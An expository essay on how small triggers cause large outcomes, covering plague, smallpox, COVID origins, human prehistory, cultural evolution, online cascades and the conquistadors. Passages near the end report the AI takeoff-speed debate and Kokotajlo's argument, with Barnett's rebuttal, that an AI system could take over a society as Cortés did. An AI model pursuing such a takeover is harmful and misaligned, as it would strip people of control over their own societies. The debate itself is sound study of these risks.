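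*Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, lives mainly in wild rodents, and fleas carry it to other animals and people. The Black Death, a plague epidemic, reached the Mediterranean in 1347. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* dates its arrival in Byzantine lands to August and September, in Sicily to October, and in Egypt and southern France to November.

Nobody counted the dead across Europe, and the estimates differ widely. *Validation of Inverse Seasonal Peak Mortality in Medieval Plagues* gives a range of 30 to 60 percent of Europeans. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague* cites one total of more than 50 million deaths and another of 25 million, or 30 to 40 percent of the population. The lower total implies that Europe had between 63 and 83 million people, and 50 million deaths would have been 60 to 80 percent of them. The higher total therefore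 requires either a larger population or a death rate of at least 60 percent, the top of the usual range.

*Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* used ancient pollen to look for abandoned farmland, and concluded that mortality varied much more between regions than a single continent-wide percentage suggests.

In 2025, the historian Martin Bauch and the geographer Ulf Büntgen proposed an explanation for why the plague came to Europe in 1347, described in the University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events*. One or more volcanoes erupted around 1345, and the haze cooled southern Europe. Tree rings from the Spanish Pyrenees record unusually cold, wet summers from 1345 to 1347, and written sources from those years mention persistent cloud and dark lunar eclipses. Harvests failed around the Mediterranean, so in 1347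 Venice, Genoa and Pisa bought grain from the Golden Horde, the Mongol state north of the Black Sea. The ships most likely carried infected fleas as well.

The geography of the outbreak supports the last part of this chain. According to *Palaeoecological data*, plague spread from the main grain ports in January 1348 but hardly spread in north-western Italy, which did not depend on grain from overseas. Bauch adds that Milan, Rome and many other Italian cities probably escaped because they did not need to import grain after 1345.

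The eruption is harder to establish as a cause. No one has identified the volcano, though Science News' *A volcanic eruption might have helped bring the Black Plague to Europe* reports that it was probably in the tropics. Italian merchants had bought large amounts of Black Sea grain before an embargo interrupted the trade. They would probably have gone back when the embargo ended in 1347, even after good harvests, though perhaps with fewer ships.

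The plague had other routes west. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* reports that it reached Alexandria in 1347, probably through Egypt's own trade with the Golden Horde, and that refugees carried it along the Black Sea coast. The failed harvests may therefore explain when and where plague entered Italy better than why it reached Europe at all. Without them, it might have arrived a few years later or through different ports.

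The chain also goes back further. Gravestones near Lake Issyk-Kul in Kyrgyzstan record a sudden rise in deaths in 1338 and 1339. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* reports that ancient DNA from two of the cemeteries links those deaths to the Black Death. Other researchers think the plague began spreading in Asia as early as the mid-thirteenth century. If so, it had been moving among people and rodents for a century before the Italian ships sailed.

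### Smallpox in Mexico

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in 1520 with a Spanish expedition from Cuba. By autumn it was killing people in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, months before the siege that brought down the Aztec state.

Nobody in Mexico had been exposed to smallpox before, because the Americas had been cut off from the populations in which it circulated. In Spain, most adults had survived it as children and were immune for life. Suppose R was 5 in both places. In a Spanish town where four fifths of the people were immune, each case would have infected one other person on average, while in Tenochtitlan it would have infected five.

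The lack of immunity also meant that parents and children fell ill at the same time. Nahua accounts collected later in the century by the friar Bernardino de Sahagún describe people starving because nobody was well enough to bring them food. The number of deaths therefore depended partly on how many people were ill at once, as well as on how dangerous the infection was to each person. Some researchers have suggested that inherited differences in immunity made matters worse, but these are difficult to separate from the effects of hunger, war and a first encounter with the disease.

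Estimates of the total loss depend heavily on how many people lived in Mexico before 1520. The historians Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah put the population of central Mexico at about 25 million, falling to about 1 million by the early seventeenth century. Ángel Rosenblat estimated only about 4.5 million for the whole of Mexico. Cook and Borah relied partly on Aztec tribute records, which can be converted into population figures only by assuming how much each household paid and how many people lived in it.

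Smallpox alone is unlikely to explain a decline that lasted a century. A population that loses 30 percent and then grows by 1 percent a year returns to its original size in 36 years. In Mexico, further epidemics struck before the population could recover. The worst came in 1545 and 1576. Their cause is still uncertain, though researchers have found DNA from a type of *Salmonella* in people buried during the 1545 epidemic.

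The conquest also made recovery harder. The siege of Tenochtitlan killed many people directly and cut off the city's food. Afterwards, Spanish colonists demanded labour and tribute, which took people from their fields and families. Officials later moved scattered villagers into denser towns, where infections could spread more easily.

The Caribbean island of Hispaniola suggests how much damage such conditions could do, because its population collapsed under Spanish rule before the first recorded smallpox epidemic there began in 1518. A Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 Taíno, the island's native people, while even low estimates for 1492 are around 100,000. Other infections may have arrived earlier, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to forced labour. In Mexico, the first epidemic would probably have killed a large share of the population even in peacetime. The population's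 failure to recover owed much more to war and forced labour, though we have no records of how many deaths each caused.

### COVID-19 and the introductions that failed

Governments had recorded more than 670 million cases of COVID-19 by February 2023, according to *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic*. Science-Based Medicine reports more than 7 million deaths by April 2024. Counts of excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years, suggest a much higher toll, perhaps 18 million by the end of 2021. Yet the virus could easily have disappeared after infecting one or two people.

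Pekar and colleagues reached this conclusion by combining genetics with simulation. They compared 583 virus genomes collected in China up to April 2020. The virus gains mutations at a fairly steady rate of about two a month, so the differences between genomes show roughly when their last common ancestor existed. The estimate was 9 December 2019, with a range of 17 November to 20 December. But newspapers had reported cases dating from 17 November, and a scientific paper had described one from 1 December. If these dates are right, the earliest branches of the virus's family tree had probably died out before anyone sequenced them.

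Genomes alone cannot show how long the virus had been spreading before that ancestor. The team therefore simulated outbreaks that began with one infected person and grew at the speed seen in Wuhan. They concluded that the first infection in Hubei province probably happened around 4 November, or around 17 November if the reports of November cases were wrong.

About 70 percent of the simulated outbreaks died out. A typical failed outbreak consisted of one infection and ended by day 8, and none infected more than 44 people. When the team halved the number of contacts to represent a rural community, 94.5 percent died out.

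When Pekar and colleagues gave everyone a similar number of contacts, about 84 percent of outbreaks died out instead of 70 percent, which seems to contradict Lloyd-Smith's result. The difference is probably because Lloyd-Smith's group kept R fixed while changing how unevenly people spread the disease. Evening out contacts lowers R, even if the average number of contacts stays the same, because people with many contacts are both more likely to catch a disease and more likely to pass it on.

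The early genomes fall into two groups, A and B, which differ by two mutations. In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) later made the more controversial argument that the virus had passed from animals to people at least twice, once for each group. About 78 percent of their simulated introductions died out after an average of two infections, so they estimated that it would have taken about eight introductions, with a range of 2 to 23, for two to take hold.

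They originally calculated that the genetic evidence was 60 times more probable with two successful introductions than with one. After other researchers found errors, a correction reduced this ratio to about 4. McCowan (2025), in *Purported quantitative support for multiple introductions of SARS-CoV-2 into humans*, argues that the calculation still applied stricter tests to the single-introduction explanation. When he applied the same tests to both, the ratio fell to 0.5 or less, which slightly favours one introduction. His paper is a single-author preprint. His larger set of simulations gave a dying-out rate of 78.4 percent, so that rate does not depend on this dispute.

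These failed introductions are simulated, and nobody has identified a real one in Wuhan from before the pandemic. Later introductions elsewhere are better documented. Researchers at first thought the outbreak in Washington State descended from the virus found in the first known patient there, but *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* found strong support for a separate, later introduction from Hubei. Health officials' quick work probably helped stop the first introduction, so this case does not show how often introductions fail by chance.

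How the first person caught the virus remains disputed. It may have passed to people from bats, either directly or through another species. Or the first infection may have resulted from an accident connected with research in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related viruses. An expert panel reported to the WHO (2025) that the weight of available evidence suggested an animal origin. The panel could not settle the question because China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at its laboratories.

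NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) explains that supporters of an animal origin point to the early cases clustered around the Huanan market, which sold live animals that could carry the virus. Supporters of a laboratory origin note that the Chinese data are incomplete and that nobody has found an infected animal at the market. Some US intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident with low to moderate confidence, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents it as the true origin.

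Two separate introductions of the virus into humans would be easier to explain with a market full of infected animals than with a laboratory accident, but a single introduction is compatible with either origin. The chance that an outbreak dies out after the first infection depends on how that person's contacts spread the virus, regardless of how the person caught it.

### What a pathogen's size explains

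The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is just under 30,000 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so the genome would fit in about 7.5 kilobytes. It can be this short because the virus relies on its host for most of the copying process. The virus has no energy supply and no ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, so it uses a human cell's ribosomes, energy and raw materials to make more viruses. The plague bacterium, whose genome has more than 4 million letters, builds its own proteins, but it still needs animals to feed on and fleas to carry it between them.

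A virus's small size helps to explain why it depends so completely on its host and why people can carry it without noticing, but not how far it travels. Merchants had built the route from the Black Sea to Italy over more than a century, Spanish ships linked Cuba to Mexico, and airlines connected Hong Kong to Singapore and Toronto. In each case the pathogen spread through transport that people had paid for and maintained for other reasons.

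Genome length also does not predict how much damage a virus does. The 2003 SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2 have genomes of almost the same length and copy themselves in human cells in much the same way. Yet there were 8,422 known cases of SARS and about 80,000 times as many recorded cases of COVID-19. A major reason is that people with COVID-19 often pass the virus on before they have symptoms, whereas SARS patients were most infectious once they were seriously ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them before they infected many others.

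## Human expansion: from a small African population to the whole planet

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, and those with roots outside Africa descend mostly from a small population that left the continent about 50,000 years ago. People took tens of thousands of years to spread from Africa to the other continents, and they had to learn how to live in each new region. A virus, by contrast, can reach every continent within months because people carry it along existing routes.

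A population can grow this much with only slightly more births than deaths, if the difference lasts long enough. Suppose 10,000 people had become 8.3 billion over 50,000 years at a constant growth rate. That is just under 20 doublings, or one every 2,500 years. With 25-year generations, each would have been only 0.7 percent larger than the last (R = 1.007). The actual growth rate was far from constant, and the most recent doubling took about 50 years.

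### Early population sizes

Two people from a small population are more likely to share a recent ancestor than two people from a large one. Geneticists can therefore estimate ancient population sizes from differences in the DNA of living people. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known low estimate. It analysed 3,154 people's genomes and concluded that human ancestors were reduced to about 1,280 breeding individuals from roughly 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, because this number leaves out children and adults who had no descendants.

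Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact* (2024), Deng, Nielsen and Song pointed out that Hu's group had found it only in African populations. The ancestors of Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so any earlier bottleneck should have affected both.

Hu's method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants occur once in a sample, how many occur twice, and so on, and searches for a population history that would produce those counts. Very different histories can produce almost the same counts. Deng and colleagues constructed one with only a mild decline and simulated DNA from it. Two other methods recovered the mild decline, but FitCoal produced a severe bottleneck. In *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) also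 found that a history with the bottleneck fitted the real data worse than one without it.

Members of the original group replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi, the program Deng's group had used to construct the milder history, against ten billion simulations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal's predictions matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's were much less accurate. FitCoal also recovered a severe bottleneck from data simulated with one, and the group now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

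If other researchers confirm that last result, it removes one objection. But a method that finds a real bottleneck may still indicate one that never happened, which is the error Deng and colleagues described.

The fossil evidence is also ambiguous. Zhou's group cites a gap in the African fossil record, but Chris Stringer, quoted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, notes that people occupied several known sites during the supposed bottleneck. According to Popular Archaeology, he and Nick Ashton suggested that the bottleneck's effects on the wider human population were limited or brief.

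Changes in how a population was divided can also look like changes in its size. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) concluded that two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80 and 20 percent of modern ancestry. They did find a strong bottleneck in the population that contributed the 80 percent, but it came soon after the separation, about half a million years before the one Hu's group reported.

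The evidence for smaller populations in more recent times is less controversial. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population throughout most of modern-human demographic history* estimated that the breeding populations ancestral to Europeans and Asians fell to 9 and 8 percent of their earlier peaks between 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The population ancestral to the Khoisan, a group of southern African peoples, fell only to 74 percent of its peak.

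### Founding groups

People first reached Sahul, the continent that then joined Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania, around 65,000 to 50,000 years ago or earlier, according to *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*. They had to cross stretches of sea up to 90 kilometres wide. *Papuan mitochondrial genomes and the settlement of Sahul* cites a model that put the founding population at 1,300 to 1,550 people.

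*Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* used simulations to test whether people could have settled Sahul by drifting there by chance. Enough people arrived to sustain a population only if the sea swept adults off the islands in unrealistically large numbers and unrealistically often, so the first settlers probably sailed there deliberately. The figure of 1,300 is roughly the smallest group that could have avoided dying out. Nobody knows how many people came, and smaller groups could have arrived earlier and disappeared.

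New Zealand's founders arrived much later, around 1300. Geneticists first estimated that they included about 70 women, and a later calculation raised this to about 190. Both estimates rely partly on the low genetic diversity of modern Māori, but Scoop (2012) reports a suggestion that deaths from European diseases may have reduced that diversity. If there were 190 women and as many men, the population grew by just over 1 percent a year, slightly faster than the world's population is growing now, to reach the roughly 100,000 people who lived there when James Cook arrived in 1769.

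A few hundred people could fill these islands because they brought sweet potatoes, dogs and seagoing canoes, along with the skills earlier generations of Polynesians had developed to use them.

### A wider range of habitats

*Homo sapiens* left Africa long before the migration that populated the rest of the world. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists evidence of people in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia about 177,000 years ago and in China between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago. These groups contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of people alive today.

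Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, looked for what had changed. They collected data on 479 layers, dated to between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago, from African archaeological sites, and matched each to a reconstruction of the local climate and vegetation at the time. They then compared two statistical models, one in which people always preferred the same conditions and moved only when the climate changed, and another in which the conditions people could live in changed over time.

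More sites survive from recent periods, which could make it look as if people had spread when they had not. The team therefore drew 100 samples with sites spread evenly through time, and 91 of them strongly supported the model with changing preferences. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used deserts and the forests of West and Central Africa. By the time of the lasting departure from Africa, they could already live in a much wider range of places than their ancestors.

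Hallett and colleagues do not know what caused the change. They argue against a single widespread invention or a sudden increase in intelligence, because complex weapons and signs of symbolic behaviour appeared earlier, and large cumulative changes in the archaeological record came later. They caution that a wider range need not mean a larger population. The wider range may have mattered mainly because people who moved between habitats met other groups more often.

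*A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa immediately preceded the out-of-Africa migration* proposes a more specific trigger, a movement of people from southern to eastern Africa soon after 70,000 years ago. The evidence for this movement comes from DNA inherited through the mother. These people may have brought skills and customs from the south, but the DNA can't show whether they did.

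### Bigger brains

One ape spread across the planet while the others stayed in tropical forests, and the biological explanation starts with the brain. A typical human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee. It has around 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the estimate for chimpanzees. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that this is about the number of neurons an ordinary primate brain would have if it were scaled up to that size.

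In 2005, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium found that humans and chimpanzees differ in only about 1.2 percent of the DNA letters that can be lined up between them. The difference is several times larger if it includes stretches that only one species has. Most of these changes have no known effect, but a few seem to affect how the brain grows. One gene, ARHGAP11B, exists only in the human line, and when researchers added it to marmoset monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded outer brain.

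Small genetic changes can have such effects because neurons come from precursor cells that divide repeatedly. An extra round of division doubles the number of cells, and the gene that causes it doesn't have to specify each new cell.

Brain size does not explain the timing. Some people had brains close to the modern size 300,000 years ago, and Neanderthals' brains were as large as ours, yet neither group spread across the world. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others. This suggests that much of the biological difference between humans and other apes lies in the ability to acquire culture.

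The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, where the Yandruwandha people had long found enough to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently without the preparation that makes it safe to live on. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All three men had human brains, but they lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had accumulated over many generations.

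### How a population can lose a skill

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how such knowledge grows or disappears. Everybody in a population of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, because copying is difficult. The results vary, however, and β measures how much. A few learners match or surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. A larger population has more learners and therefore a better chance of an exceptional one. The average change in skill per generation is

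β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Skill improves if this is positive and declines if it is negative, so each skill needs a minimum population, N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). Harder skills have a higher α/β:

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Smallest population that maintains it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 11 | 33,600 |

A population of 4,000 would keep improving at skills with a difficulty of 5 or 7 but would slowly lose those with a difficulty of 9 or 11, even if nobody became less intelligent. As with R in a chain reaction, a modest change in conditions can turn growth into decline.

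Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Bone tools and fish bones both disappear from the archaeological record around 3,500 years ago. European observers recorded only about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than on the mainland. Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had once shared skills with a much larger population and could not maintain the most difficult ones alone. The long delay between isolation and these losses fits the model, because a skill just beyond a population's limit declines very slowly.

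The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment, including how risky their food supply is and how often they move. Some critics doubted that giving up fish was a loss, since seals and shellfish could provide more energy for less work. The mainland toolkit is also a poor baseline, because people there may have invented some of its tools after the separation.

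Krist Vaesen and colleagues extended the criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Henrich's result depends on everyone being able to find and copy the most skilled person, so a large population has less of an advantage if children learn mostly from their parents. Comparisons between living and recent societies have also produced conflicting results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found no such pattern among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits varied more closely with environmental risk.

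Maxime Derex and colleagues' *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013) varied group size while holding the environment constant. People played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player was shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then chose which to build in each round and could learn from other members' attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both designs in use.

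The experiment supports Henrich's mechanism, but its players could easily see how others had done, an assumption Vaesen's group questioned. Derex and Boyd later found that partly separated groups could do better than fully connected ones of the same size, because they tried more varied solutions before combining them. The number of people is therefore only part of the explanation. Tasmania remains a plausible example of loss through isolation, but one island with an incomplete record isn't enough to separate isolation from other causes.

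### More people, more ideas

Henrich's model takes the size of the population as given. The economist Michael Kremer added a return path in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), so that people produce ideas and ideas support more people. He assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can then use it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed that the population grows until it reaches the limit that technology allows. Together, these assumptions make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size:

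dN/dt = cN².

This is the growth law with an exponent of 2, so the population would become infinite in a finite time. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a very similar curve to population estimates in 1960 and, partly as a joke, calculated that this would happen on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula gives more than a trillion people for October 2026.

Kremer compared his model with population estimates running from 125,000 people a million years ago to more than 5 billion in 1990. The population tended to grow faster when it was larger, with the growth rate rising by roughly half a percentage point for every additional billion people. This pattern ended in the 1960s, when growth peaked at about 2 percent a year and then fell. Kremer attributed the fall to richer people choosing to have fewer children, which meant that additional ideas no longer increased the population.

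The close fit depends heavily on the last two centuries. If the half-point rule had held from the year 1, the population would have grown from Kremer's figure of 170 million to more than 1.1 billion by the year 1000, compared with 265 million in his figures. The model's growth rate for that millennium is wrong by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, which barely affects the overall fit, but the error compounds over a thousand years.

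The early figures are also partly guesses. No census exists for most of human history, so researchers often estimate a region's population from how many people its technology could have fed. These estimates already assume part of what Kremer wanted to test. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily or came in a few separate jumps, such as those that came with farming and industry.

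Kremer also used a test that depends less on ancient population totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age divided people into populations that had little or no contact with one another. By about 1500, the largest of them, in Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next in both population and technology, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania. On the much smaller Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out thousands of years earlier.

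The model predicts this order, but five cases is a small sample, and the regions differed in more than population. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which could explain both its larger population and its better technology.

### What the human case implies for other jumps

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky explains the rise of humans as a series of different improvements, each of which brought another valuable one within reach while natural selection kept working at the same rate. He guesses that modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, which supported language. Language then led to politics, which rewarded people who could outwit their rivals. He admits that the fossil record does not show the order of these changes.

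He describes farming in the same way. It led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing, while surplus food supported specialists. He doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thinking before writing existed, although Kremer's model assumes they did. Henrich's model gives larger populations a smaller advantage. In that model, a population of 100,000 improves at a skill with a difficulty of 7 about ten times as fast as a population of 1,000.

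The economist Robin Hanson gives more weight to shared culture than to any individual mind. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he discusses Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years before most people had heard of them. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

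Yudkowsky replied that human brains differed from Engelbart's tools in how directly each gain contributed to the next. The two sides disagree about whether human improvement took place mainly inside individual minds or in a community. A small group might repeat it alone in the first case, but in the second it would need access to the community's knowledge, or enough members to replace it.

Some people infer from human evolution that AI could also improve suddenly, and even that AI systems could rise from small numbers as humans did. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the usual argument: our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but in a geologically short time they developed language and science and came to dominate the world.

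In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for tasks that had little to do with making technology or accumulating culture. It would therefore not be surprising if simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at both. AI developers who aim at useful abilities from the start should find such changes earlier, which would make progress more gradual.

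This works only if developers have no blind spots of their own. A commenter on *continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that there were probably simple changes to chimpanzees, but asks whether we should expect people to miss the equivalent changes to AI. Developers might miss them if they train and test their systems mainly for one ability when another, neglected ability would matter more.

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, which is a different reason for caution. Genes pass on almost nothing that an animal learns during its life, so before culture most of that learning died with the animal. Once people could teach one another well, learning could accumulate over thousands of generations. AI training has no equivalent barrier, because models learn from a vast amount of human writing. A barrier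 may remain after training, however. If a model forgets the useful things it works out while helping one person, a reliable way to pass such discoveries to other models could still produce a sudden gain.

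## Why most small causes come to nothing, and what can be predicted

We know about nearly every small cause described so far because it had a large effect. Investigators asked who had burned a letter in a Colorado forest, and who had stayed on the ninth floor of a Hong Kong hotel, only because a fire and an epidemic followed. Nobody keeps a list of the campfires that went out or the sick travellers who infected no one. Someone who looks only at the small causes that had large effects will overestimate how often this happens, an error called survivorship bias.

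### One cascade in four thousand

Online sharing is one of the few areas where researchers can count the failures too, because the platforms record every post. For *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel, Anderson and colleagues followed nearly a billion cascades that began on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. Each cascade started when somebody posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition, and included everyone who then passed the link on.

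The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, including the original. About one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. The cascades that Goel and colleagues call viral hits occurred closer to once in a million.

A simple chain reaction, in which every post is equally likely to attract reposts, would not produce these figures. Since T = 1/(1 − R), an average size of 1.3 implies an R of about 0.23. At that R, we would not expect even one cascade of 100 in a billion attempts, but there were 219,855.

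Large cascades were possible because a few accounts had tens of millions of followers. To see how content had spread, the researchers measured the average number of steps between two people in a cascade. This is about 2 when everyone reposts from a single source, and it rises as chains of reposts branch and lengthen. For pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was below 3, so most of them became popular mainly by reaching a huge audience directly, not by passing from friend to friend. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, so they spread more from person to person, perhaps because fewer large accounts promote them.

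Goel's group also simulated sharing on an artificial network of 25 million people. The simulation reproduced many features of the real cascades even when every piece of content was equally infectious and only the number of followers varied. A post can therefore become a hit without being better than the posts that failed, though the simulation doesn't prove that real hits are no better.

A low base rate also limits what anyone can learn from successes. Suppose that some trait makes a post ten times as likely to reach 100 posts. Someone who studied only large cascades would often find the trait, and might conclude that it made them succeed. Yet 399 of every 400 posts with the trait would still fall short of 100. Duncan Watts, who worked on the Twitter study and devised the network model of thresholds, made a similar point in a 2004 interview quoted by The Society Pages. He said that you can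 always find the people who started a trend once it has taken off, but if something about those people caused it, they should have been driving all the other trends too.

### How much Cortés contributed

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a famous case of a few people overturning a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured the capital of an empire of several million people. These figures come from AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who warns that he is not a historian.

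By the final assault, however, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. Most of these warriors came from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule, and without them his army could not have besieged the capital. Cortés was the trigger, but he depended on standing conditions that included this resentment.

The surviving accounts may also exaggerate his role. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war. Men who hoped for land and titles also had reason to say little about their allies.

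Kokotajlo gives the Spaniards more credit, because similar conquests happened elsewhere within a few decades. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo argues that three such successes from one small part of Europe are unlikely to be luck.

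He doubts that technology is the whole explanation, since 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience of conquest and of exploiting local divisions. He concludes that a small group with modest advantages can occasionally take over a society thousands of times its size, and that an AI system might do so without overwhelming technology.

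Matthew Barnett replied in the comments that the main cause was disease, which killed far more Indigenous Americans than Europeans. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most African societies until the late nineteenth century, although many of these had technology no better than the Aztecs'. Africans were immune to the diseases Europeans carried. He added that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports.

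Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had killed 90 percent of the population, the Spaniards would still have been outnumbered about a thousand to one, instead of ten thousand to one. Barnett thought this arithmetic was misleading, because a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command and its harvests, so it keeps much less than a tenth of its strength.

The dates support Kokotajlo on one point, since smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and allied with Tlaxcala. For a time, he limited his claim to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he dropped this limit after reading three long history books. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk, also reports that his reading had not changed his overall opinion.

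Several conquistador expeditions failed, although he answers the charge that he chose his cases selectively by saying that few did. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya fighters killed about half of Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's men on the coast of Yucatán, and he died of his wounds. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528. Of the roughly 300 people who marched inland with him, four reached Mexico.

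Narváez had steel weapons, guns and horses, but he found no empire whose subjects were ready to help him fight it. The conquests show that a small group can sometimes take over a large society, but in Mexico the Spanish succeeded because much of that society fought on their side. We cannot tell from three successes how often such attempts work.

### Influential people and easily influenced people

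Marketers often try to start a trend by finding the few people whose opinions others follow. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007) tested this strategy with Watts's threshold model, in simulated networks of 10,000 people. Watts and Dodds defined "influentials" as the 10 percent who influenced the most others, and compared cascades that began with an influential to cascades that began with an average person.

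The structure of the network mattered much more than who went first. Large cascades were possible only in some networks, and in those almost anyone could start one. When people influenced three others on average, an influential reached about six, but the cascades influentials started were barely larger than anyone else's. Cascades spread through a critical mass of people whom a single contact could persuade, and these people were usually less influential than the top 10 percent.

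Influentials made more difference in networks that could only just support a large cascade. Watts and Dodds also tried a more unequal network, in which the most influential person reached about 40 times as many people as the average. At the lower edge of the range where large cascades were possible, influentials in this network started cascades more than ten times the average size. But cascades generally did worse there than in the more equal network, because so much influence was concentrated in a few people that the easily persuaded had fewer others to pass an idea on to.

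Watts and Dodds deliberately left celebrities and mass media out of these simulations, so the results don't conflict with the Twitter data, where the biggest cascades usually depended on somebody with a huge audience. A singer who posts a video to 20 million followers reaches people more as a television station does than as a persuasive friend does.

In the main model, as in Watts's earlier work, well-connected people are also harder to persuade, and the researchers had little data on real networks to check this against. The simulations show that a large cascade does not need an influential person to start it.

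### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can test whether the same songs would become hits again by releasing them to several separate groups of listeners at once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others at random to eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts started at zero in every world.

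In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose alone. But the hits often differed from world to world. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, showing participants the songs scattered across a grid the first time and listed in order of popularity the second. With the list, the gap between hits and failures was wider, and the worlds differed more in how popular each song became.

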